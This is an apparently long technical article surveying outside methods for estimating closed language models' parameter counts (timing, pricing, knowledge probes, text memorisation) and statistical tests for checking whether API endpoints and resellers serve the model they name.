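Timing only gives the product of β, *L* and *d*, so an error in one of them shifts the estimates of the others. If the width estimate were 23% too low, the same measurement would give an estimate of 42 layers. If the target ran on hardware half as fast as the reference models', the estimate would be 64 layers.

Width and depth together give a rough parameter count. For a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the formula in NightVision reduces to about

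$$P\approx 2Vd+13Ld^2$$

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, from which the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion parameters. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has different proportions, the formula gives 3.2 billion from the true width and depth. That is close to the 3.4 billion parameters active for each token but only about a tenth of the total. Ellis and colleagues used each model's actual proportions when they had them on file, but someone studying a closed model would have to guess them.

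Given an accurate width, NightVision estimated depth and parameter count with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. An error of that size would put a 32-layer model at 15 or 49 layers. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were off by about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. Below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention over the prompt no longer accounted for most of the response time. Larger token budgets did not help much with the bigger models, so the error seems to come mainly from the formula rather than noisy timing.

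The Qwen3.5 family needed a different value of β because some of its layers replace ordinary attention with an operation that takes compute in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square. These layers contribute little to the quadratic term, so the standard formula would undercount them. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family before estimating its depth, but a closed model may have a design that no open-weight family shares.

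### What changes on a commercial endpoint

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision only on open-weight models that they ran themselves. Each model ran alone on a GPU and handled one timing request at a time. They repeated the timing measurements on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the H200 and the A100, and found that a single conversion factor could adapt the fit from one to the other, with an average error of about 50%. But calculating that factor requires timing other models on the target's platform. The researchers say they have not tested varied serving environments.

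Commercial providers may split one model across many chips and process many customers' requests together. *Isonomy* (2026) reports that adding about 98,000 tokens to a request delayed the first token by 381 milliseconds for OpenAI, 759 for Gemini and 1,440 for Anthropic. If all three had the same β, Anthropic's model would have almost four times OpenAI's product of width and depth, but there is no reason to think they do. The timings also vary within one service. With 131,000 additional tokens, Anthropic's delay was 2,069 milliseconds in one set of trials and 1,405 in another, less than its delay for 98,000.

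Providers also store work from earlier requests and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, detected such caches at several providers, seven of which shared the cache between users. A cached prompt gets a faster response, which would make a model look shallower than it is. From this caching, Gu and colleagues also found evidence that OpenAI's closed embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, is a decoder-only transformer. In that design, later tokens don't affect how earlier ones are processed, so a server can reuse its work on the beginning of a prompt even if the ending changes. This inference needs only a detectable difference between fast and slow responses, so it is less sensitive to hardware than an estimate of depth.

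OpenAI lets developers switch reasoning off for some GPT-6 models, and NightVision's width measurement might work on those, but GPT-6 Astra is not one of them. Timing alone would give at most the product of Astra's width and depth, and only if the outsider knew β and could separate prefill time from the time spent reasoning before the answer. Size estimates for such a model must rely on less direct evidence, such as its knowledge, price and output speed.

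## Parameter counts estimated from open-weight models

Outsiders usually estimate a closed model's parameter count by comparing it with open-weight models whose sizes are public. They choose something that tends to grow with size, such as price or knowledge of obscure facts, and measure it on the open models, which form the calibration set. They fit a curve to the results, then take the same measurement on the closed model and read its size off the curve. This assumes that the closed model follows the same curve as the open ones. If the closed model is larger than any of them, the method also assumes that the curve continues in the same way at larger sizes.

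### Price and serving speed

Larger models cost more to run and usually generate text more slowly, so some estimates start from price and speed. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the size of GPT-4o this way. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with $30 and at most about 55 tokens per second for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on chips that cost $3 an hour. A version about one-eighth the size best matched GPT-4o's price and speed. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, GPT-4o would have about 200 billion. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

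The estimate depends heavily on the provider's profit margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil estimated that a very well optimised provider might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that price and speed. Erdil still guessed that Sonnet had only about 400 billion parameters, mainly on the assumption that Anthropic charged far more than its costs.

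*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, 2026) drew its calibration set from a catalogue of about 276 models and fitted a power law between parameter count and the price of input tokens. The fit explained 46% of the variation overall and 58% among models from 2026. Prices rose more slowly than size, so doubling the price roughly quadruples the estimate under the 2026 fit. GPT-5.4, at $2.50 per million tokens, came out at 11.5 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.6, at $5, came out at 46 trillion, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion.

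The fits for different years also give inconsistent estimates. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than GPT-5.4, but its estimated size was more than six times as large because it was released in 2025 and the 2025 curve is steeper. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $21, twelve times as much as GPT-5.2, and the same curve put its size at about 145,000 trillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues present this figure as a failure of extrapolation, since no other model in their data was as expensive.

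### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Prices also reflect chips, server software and business strategy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to avoid these influences by measuring how much factual knowledge a model has stored. Better training can help a small model solve harder maths problems, but a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, that takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that networks store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that has memorised more facts should therefore need more parameters.

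Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of them could answer. One first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, and one seventh-tier question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Many of the harder questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and the name of one paper, system, institution or co-author. A separate model marks the answers, and each tested model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores.

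Li published the paper in April 2026 and revised it by July. The revised version fits a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A=0.159\,\log_{10}N+0.242$$

Here *A* is accuracy and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). To estimate the size of a closed model, we solve for *N*:

$$N=10^{(A-0.242)/0.159}$$

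GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. If it had scored five points lower, a difference of about 65 questions, the estimate would have been 2.3 trillion, because $10^{0.05/0.159}$ is about 2.1. Li's 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5, which corresponds to only eight points of accuracy either way.

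Li tested the method on open models by leaving out each one in turn and estimating its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy on knowledge questions correlated more strongly with the total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) than with the active number (R² = 0.41). Testing a model's knowledge may therefore help estimate its total size, including parameters that don't affect response time.

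Accuracy at a given size also did not depend noticeably on a model's release date. This matters because a calibration set always contains some older models. By contrast, scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the size of newer ones.

Size estimates based on knowledge can differ greatly from those based on price. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.2, which implies that it is about 1.1 times as large by Li's line, while the price regression implies that it is about 1,900 times as large. Customers of the Pro version are probably paying for more computation per answer.

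### How the scoring rule changed the estimates

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Two researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence then re-ran Li's code and found that much of this number came from a scoring rule that, according to the paper, was not used.

In April, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a small model that guessed at everything could get a negative score on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code set any tier score below zero to zero. With this floor, models under 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 and those above 500 billion about 0.57. Removing the floor lowered these averages to −0.39 and 0.51. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.52 to 0.90, so a given lead in score implied a much smaller lead in size.

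Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 used a name shared by at least two people with many citations.

Removing both the floor and the doubtful questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence did not claim this figure was correct. Removing the floor worsened the fit to open models, lowering R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widening the interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7 in either direction. They concluded that an estimate this sensitive to scoring choices is weak evidence of the model's true size.

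Li accepted the criticism and replied with estimates under different scoring rules, calculating each once with all the open models and once with only the mixture-of-experts models.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R², all open models | GPT-5.5, all open models | GPT-5.5, mixture-of-experts only | Claude Opus 4.7, all open models | Claude Opus 4.7, mixture-of-experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
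| None | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6T | 10.4T | 1.7T | 2.0T |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3T | 8.4T | 2.8T | 2.9T |
| 0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1T | 4.2T | 1.8T | 2.3T |
| 1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8T | 7.8T | 3.6T | 3.4T |
| 1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9T | 2.6T | 1.9T | 2.5T |

T stands for trillion parameters. The 9.7 trillion in the April paper was for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on.

GPT-5.5's answers are the same in every row, but its estimated size varies from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. With no penalty, its estimate is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, and in the last row the two are about equal. Li originally chose the rule with the highest R², but R² only measures how well the line fits models of known size, nearly all of them under a trillion parameters. With a penalty of 0.5, R² is 0.920 with the floor and 0.878 without it, while the estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of 2.7. Li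 wrote that coding agents had produced the paper in about four days, without outside review, and that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The July revision removes the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. It also drops 89 doubtful questions, gives intervals with its estimates, and calls the results "effective knowledge capacity". Li argues that the simplest rule is best because nobody can tune it towards a desired answer. That is a good reason to prefer the rule, but it does not make the estimate of 4.7 trillion more likely to be correct. With an unfloored penalty of 1, the revised data still give an estimate of 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5.

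It is also unclear why the estimate changed so much under the same rule. Without a penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters in Li's reply and 4.7 trillion in July. According to Li, removing the doubtful questions changes such estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must have another cause. The revision also still contains some old numbers. Its abstract reports the April fit, and its estimate for Nemotron-70B is about 490 billion parameters in the text but 86 billion in the results table.

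The relationship between knowledge and size has held up better. Benjamin and Lawrence found a strong correlation among open models, with R² between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the method. The finding that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size also held in every check they ran.

### Refusals that look like missing knowledge

When wrong answers carry no penalty, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model that refuses when unsure therefore gets a lower size estimate than a model of the same size that guesses and is sometimes right. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, with reasoning off, show how large this effect may be.

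| Model | Accuracy | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

The estimated size of Anthropic's flagship falls by more than 80% over two releases. Li attributes the decline to the later models refusing far more often, and treats the estimates for those models as lower bounds.

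Claude Opus 4.1 gives clearer evidence that accuracy can change for reasons other than size. It scored 56.1% with reasoning off and 70.7% with it on. Li's formula converts these scores into estimates of about 100 billion and 850 billion parameters for the same model.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would mean a fall from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of fifth-tier questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may still have stored the answers, but Li acknowledges that the refusals cannot show this.

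Penalising wrong answers raises the size estimates for cautious models and lowers them for models that guess. With the floor in place, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 increases the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion parameters to 1.2 trillion and reduces the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses. When it failed to answer a hard question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing at least 98% of the time.

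### Checks against known sizes

The line can be far off for large open models near the top of its range. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its accuracy implies only 181 billion with reasoning off and 2.2 trillion with reasoning on. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its accuracy with reasoning off implies 1.5 trillion. The reasoning-off estimates therefore make Flash about eight times as large as Pro, when it is less than a fifth of the size.

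Li's calibration set has only two anchors at a trillion parameters or more, V4 Pro and the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 family, so estimates of several trillion rely on extrapolation. The usual 3.2-fold interval does not fully account for this. Li also excluded some models from the calibration because they refused too often or had lost knowledge in later training. An outsider can see how often a closed model refuses, but not how much knowledge it lost in later training.

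The developers of the leading closed models have not published sizes against which the estimates could be checked, but figures have been reported for two of xAI's models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters without giving a source. Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion. According to *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (gentic.news, 2026), Elon Musk told a blogger that Grok 4.20 had about 500 billion. Li's July estimate is 689 billion, whereas the April estimates were about 540 billion with reasoning and 110 billion without it.

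Both July estimates are close to the reported figures, but this is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's confirmation of the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured, because one figure is second-hand and the other has no stated origin. The method was less accurate on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for which Li lists no size. The model's accuracy of 63.5% implies about 300 billion parameters, but a later study by Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore lists it at a trillion. The estimate is therefore off by a factor of 3.4, just outside the 90% interval.

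### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured how well models continue popular texts, rather than how well they answer obscure questions. It used texts that almost every developer has probably trained on, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. A prompt might contain "be or not to be that is the" and ask for the next word. Larger models tend to remember more of these texts, so they get more words right.

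The test uses 37 famous texts and fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, Nikolić took 100 fragments and used five differently phrased prompts to ask each model for the next word, counting a fragment as correct if any of the five answers was right. Four obscure texts provided a baseline for general skill at predicting words. Each model received two accuracy scores for every text and length, one with the baseline subtracted and one without, for a total of 444.

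Principal component analysis then reduced these numbers to a single index, *z*. It finds the weighted sum that separates the models most. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense models, which use all their weights for every token:

$$N=41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

Raising *z* by 1 multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size, so halving an estimate gives a cautious lower bound. Two of the 19 models, Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, have 405 billion parameters each, but the estimates from Li's questions were 22 and 58 billion.

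A second test compares two models by taking the difference between their average accuracies on each of 37 texts. If neither model had an advantage, each would be equally likely to come out ahead on any given text. The test flips the signs of the differences in many combinations and checks how often the total is at least as large as the one observed. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić judges the first model to be larger. Among the dense models, about 91% of these judgements were correct, and the test detected 87% of the pairs in which the first model was larger.

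Both tests assume models have had similar exposure to the texts. Nikolić found that the famous texts ranked similarly across models by how easy they were to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This supports the assumption, though a developer could train a model not to reproduce certain books, which would make it look smaller.

For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound, reasoning that such a model cannot remember more than a dense model with the same total parameter count. The bound is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the model beats in the direct comparison, whichever is higher. Nikolić reports valid bounds for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, ranging from 11% of the true size for MiMo-V2-Pro (111 billion out of a trillion) to 86% for WizardLM-2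 8x22B (151 billion out of 176 billion).

The WizardLM result is doubtful. The figure of 176 billion parameters is 8 times 22 billion, but the model is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. The experts share some weights, so multiplying by 8 counts those weights several times. If the true size is 141 billion, the bound of 151 billion is too high, and 15 of the 16 bounds are valid. The estimate from the curve, before halving, was 302 billion, which exceeds both sizes and contradicts the argument that such estimates cannot exceed the total.

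The method also requires switching off reasoning, because a model could otherwise work out the next word instead of recalling it. It therefore can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning can't be switched off. Li's questions allow reasoning, so they could in principle be used on Astra.

### Two methods on the same models

The two methods give very different numbers for some closed models.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's curve, before halving |
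|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion | 122 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion | 563 billion |

These figures are consistent, because 111 billion is a lower bound and a model with 2.2 trillion parameters exceeds it. Nikolić's bounds are low partly because the direct comparison can only return the size of one of the 19 dense models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 share a bound of 111 billion because that is the size of Command A, an open model from Cohere. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models, but two models that beat Command A could still differ tenfold in size.

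If the closed models are mixtures of experts, their bounds may also be low because the curve comes from dense models. The loosest bound on an open mixture-of-experts model was 11% of the true size. If GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, its bound is only 5% of its true size. A size between about 700 billion and 1 trillion parameters would be within Li's interval and would make the bound no looser than the one for MiMo-V2-Pro. This argument is rough because 16 models are too few to show how loose such bounds can get.

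The methods also rank GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. Li's estimates put GPT-4.1 at almost three times the size of Sonnet, while Nikolić's curve puts Sonnet at more than four times the size of GPT-4.1. At least one of the two measures must be affected by something other than total size, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to guess, differences in training data, or the number of parameters active for each token.

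Combining the methods can still help. For Claude Sonnet 4, Nikolić found a lower bound of 405 billion parameters, more than eight times the 49 billion implied by the model's accuracy on Li's questions. If the bound is right, Sonnet 4's low score must be due mostly to refusals or lost knowledge, not small size. For GPT-4o, the lower bound is 111 billion, Erdil's estimate from price and speed was 200 billion, and Li's formula gives about 390 billion. These figures are reasonably consistent and suggest a model of a few hundred billion parameters.

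The estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo are harder to reconcile. Its accuracy on Li's questions implies about 245 billion parameters, while Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion, with a lower bound of 9 billion. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a width typical of a model with about 7 billion. The three results are compatible if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture-of-experts model. If it is dense and has ordinary proportions, Li's formula overestimates its size by a factor of about 35.

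## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

A customer can check whether an endpoint serves the right model by comparing its answers with those from a trusted source, without knowing the model's size or architecture. For an open-weight model, the source can be the published weights running on the customer's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be the developer's own API. Outsiders can therefore check a reseller against the developer, but can check the developer only against its own earlier answers.

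### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample problem. The reference gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and these probabilities form a distribution *P*. The endpoint has its own distribution, *Q*. The auditor draws answers from both and tests the hypothesis that *P* = *Q*. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two distributions were the same. If it falls below a threshold set in advance, often 5%, the auditor rejects the hypothesis. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the distributions differ.

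Counting how often each answer appears does not work for long texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible answers of 50 tokens, so even two samples from the same model will rarely share an answer. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a measure of similarity called a Hamming kernel.

| Source | First answer | Second answer |
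|---|---|---|
| Reference | a small town | a small village |
| Endpoint | the small town | the large town |

The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Comparing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives four more pairs, which match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, or 1 on average. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

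$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\bar{k}_{PQ}=2+2-2\times 1=2$$

If both sources served the same model, answers would on average be as similar between the groups as within them, and the MMD would be close to 0. To check whether 2 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the four answers into new groups and repeats the calculation. There are only two other ways to split them into pairs, and both give −1. Only the original grouping gives a value as high as 2, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the lowest p-value possible with four answers split into pairs, so the auditor would need more answers to show that the models differ.

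In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five open-weight models with quantised and watermarked versions of themselves. They used 25 prompts, each taken from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and drew an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt from each model being compared. The test's median power was 77.4%, but it was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

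### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta. They ran Meta's published weights at both 32 and 16 bits and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The most expensive audit cost $0.93.

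The MMD also measures how far an endpoint is from the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo is from Llama 3 8B. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama 3 8B. Its answers to the same prompt varied less than the reference's, which could be the result of a lower temperature. The researchers had requested a temperature of 1 but could not see whether Perplexity used it.

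Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed that it used quantisation, so passing does not show that an endpoint runs the original weights at full precision. Only one other provider disclosed changes that could alter the output. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and according to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication.

### Finding smaller changes with fewer requests

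The MMD test treats all mismatched tokens alike, whether the endpoint chose a likely alternative or a very unlikely one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that distinguishes these cases. The auditor runs the reference model locally and scores each answer by how far down that model's ranking of likely next tokens the answer's tokens appear. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference, then notes where the endpoint's score falls among the reference scores. If the models are the same, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its positions across the prompts spread out evenly. If the endpoint uses unlikely tokens more often than the reference does, the positions cluster at one end.

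Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to a different model. They averaged the rank-based test's power over every possible share of such requests, from none to all. For three models quantised to 4 bits, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Neither test worked well on 8-bit versions, where the highest average was 0.16. The rank-based test cannot check GPT or Claude models, because the auditor needs the model's weights.

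Log-probabilities allow much cheaper tests. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" ten times, average the log-probability of each possible first token, and compare these averages with earlier ones. A single short prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantisation usually changes weights throughout the network. The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some of which had received only one step of fine-tuning. An altered model got a higher difference score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 67% for the MMD test and 50% for guessing. Sampling an endpoint once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

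A test of whether an endpoint serves the model it names has to distinguish real changes to the model from small fluctuations in its output that occur even when the model is the same. These fluctuations come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A server's chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process together, so one customer's log-probabilities can depend on how busy the server is. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation on a single chip to this cause and proposed software that gives the same result for any number of requests. Studies of how a model's answers change with its input also have to allow for this variation.

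Rounding usually affects the text only when two tokens are almost tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses such near-ties in a test called B3IT, which needs no log-probabilities. Suppose the two most likely tokens have equal logits, and a small change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need well over 100,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few requests would be enough. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the model almost always picks that token both before and after.

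B3IT looks for near-ties by sending short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different first tokens. Limited precision and server noise make ties common enough for this to work, though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five such inputs and three requests for each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 in the laboratory. Checking every hour for a year would cost about $2.20. The MMD test reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

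B3IT can't be used on many of the leading closed models, because their APIs don't let developers lower the temperature. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, since the first token the model generates never reaches the user.

### A test with a fixed set of answers

An auditor can avoid long texts and special access by asking questions with only a few possible answers. Models asked to choose a number or colour at random tend to favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English. They asked each question 1,000 times through a trusted endpoint and stored the results. An audit then sends each question to the suspect endpoint 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

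Suppose one question asks for a choice between blue, green and red, and the auditor gets these counts.

| Answer | Reference | Endpoint | Expected from the endpoint if both are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 620 | 20 | 30.5 |
| Green | 250 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Red | 130 | 14 | 6.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The last column comes from pooling both sets of answers. Blue makes up 640 of the 1,050 answers, or 61%, so an endpoint with the same distribution should choose it about 30.5 times in 50. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

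$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The endpoint's three counts contribute 11.9 and the reference's three contribute 0.6, for a total of $\chi^2 = 12.5$. With three possible answers, the p-value is $e^{-\chi^2/2}$, or about 0.0019.

The auditor still has to combine this with the other four questions. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value into a number that becomes very large when *p* is small, and averages the results:

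$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right]\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If the other p-values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, *T* is about 33 and the combined p-value is 0.0096. The auditor can reject equality at the 5% level even though only one question showed a difference. If the endpoint's counts on that question had been 22, 17 and 11, the question's p-value would have been 0.03 and the combined p-value 0.15, too high to reject equality.

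Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 pairings of a named model with a different served model. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. For four of the named models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, counting both honest and substituted endpoints. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

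| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Changes in the experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Text from both sources | About 250 | Quantisation and watermarks | Median power 77.4% |
| Rank-based (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, and the weights running locally | 100 | Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits | Average power 0.39 to 0.64 at 4 bits, 0.05 to 0.13 at 8 bits |
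| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log-probabilities | 10 | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text at a temperature near 0 | 15 | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise | AUC 0.90 |
| Finite-choice (Miao and colleagues) | Text from both sources | 250 | Replacement by another model | Over 99.5% correct for four models |

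The finite-choice test from Miao and colleagues is the most practical for checking a reseller of a current closed model, because it needs only short pieces of text and costs very little. These results do not show that it is also the most sensitive. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek is a far larger change than one step of fine-tuning, and Miao and colleagues did not include quantised versions among their 240 pairs.

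### Changes detected in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability test to check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

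No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. A Chutes endpoint began returning different tokens with the same probabilities, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

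In the later B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One was an endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. According to Together AI's changelog, the company had redirected requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. The other seven changes remain unexplained, although two may be connected to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

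### Resellers used in research

Some researchers buy access to GPT or Gemini from unofficial resellers because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

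Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions to an endpoint and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a model other than the one named. For another three, the closest match was the named model, but the endpoint's answers were unusually far from that model's. At two resellers, the closest match for "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. At the third, the closest match for "GPT-4o-mini" was Qwen2.5-7B.

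To measure the tools' error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the model they named and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the named model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. The MMD test missed substitutions 18.67% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 3%, testing 24 endpoints that all served the models they named would produce about one mismatch, not 11.

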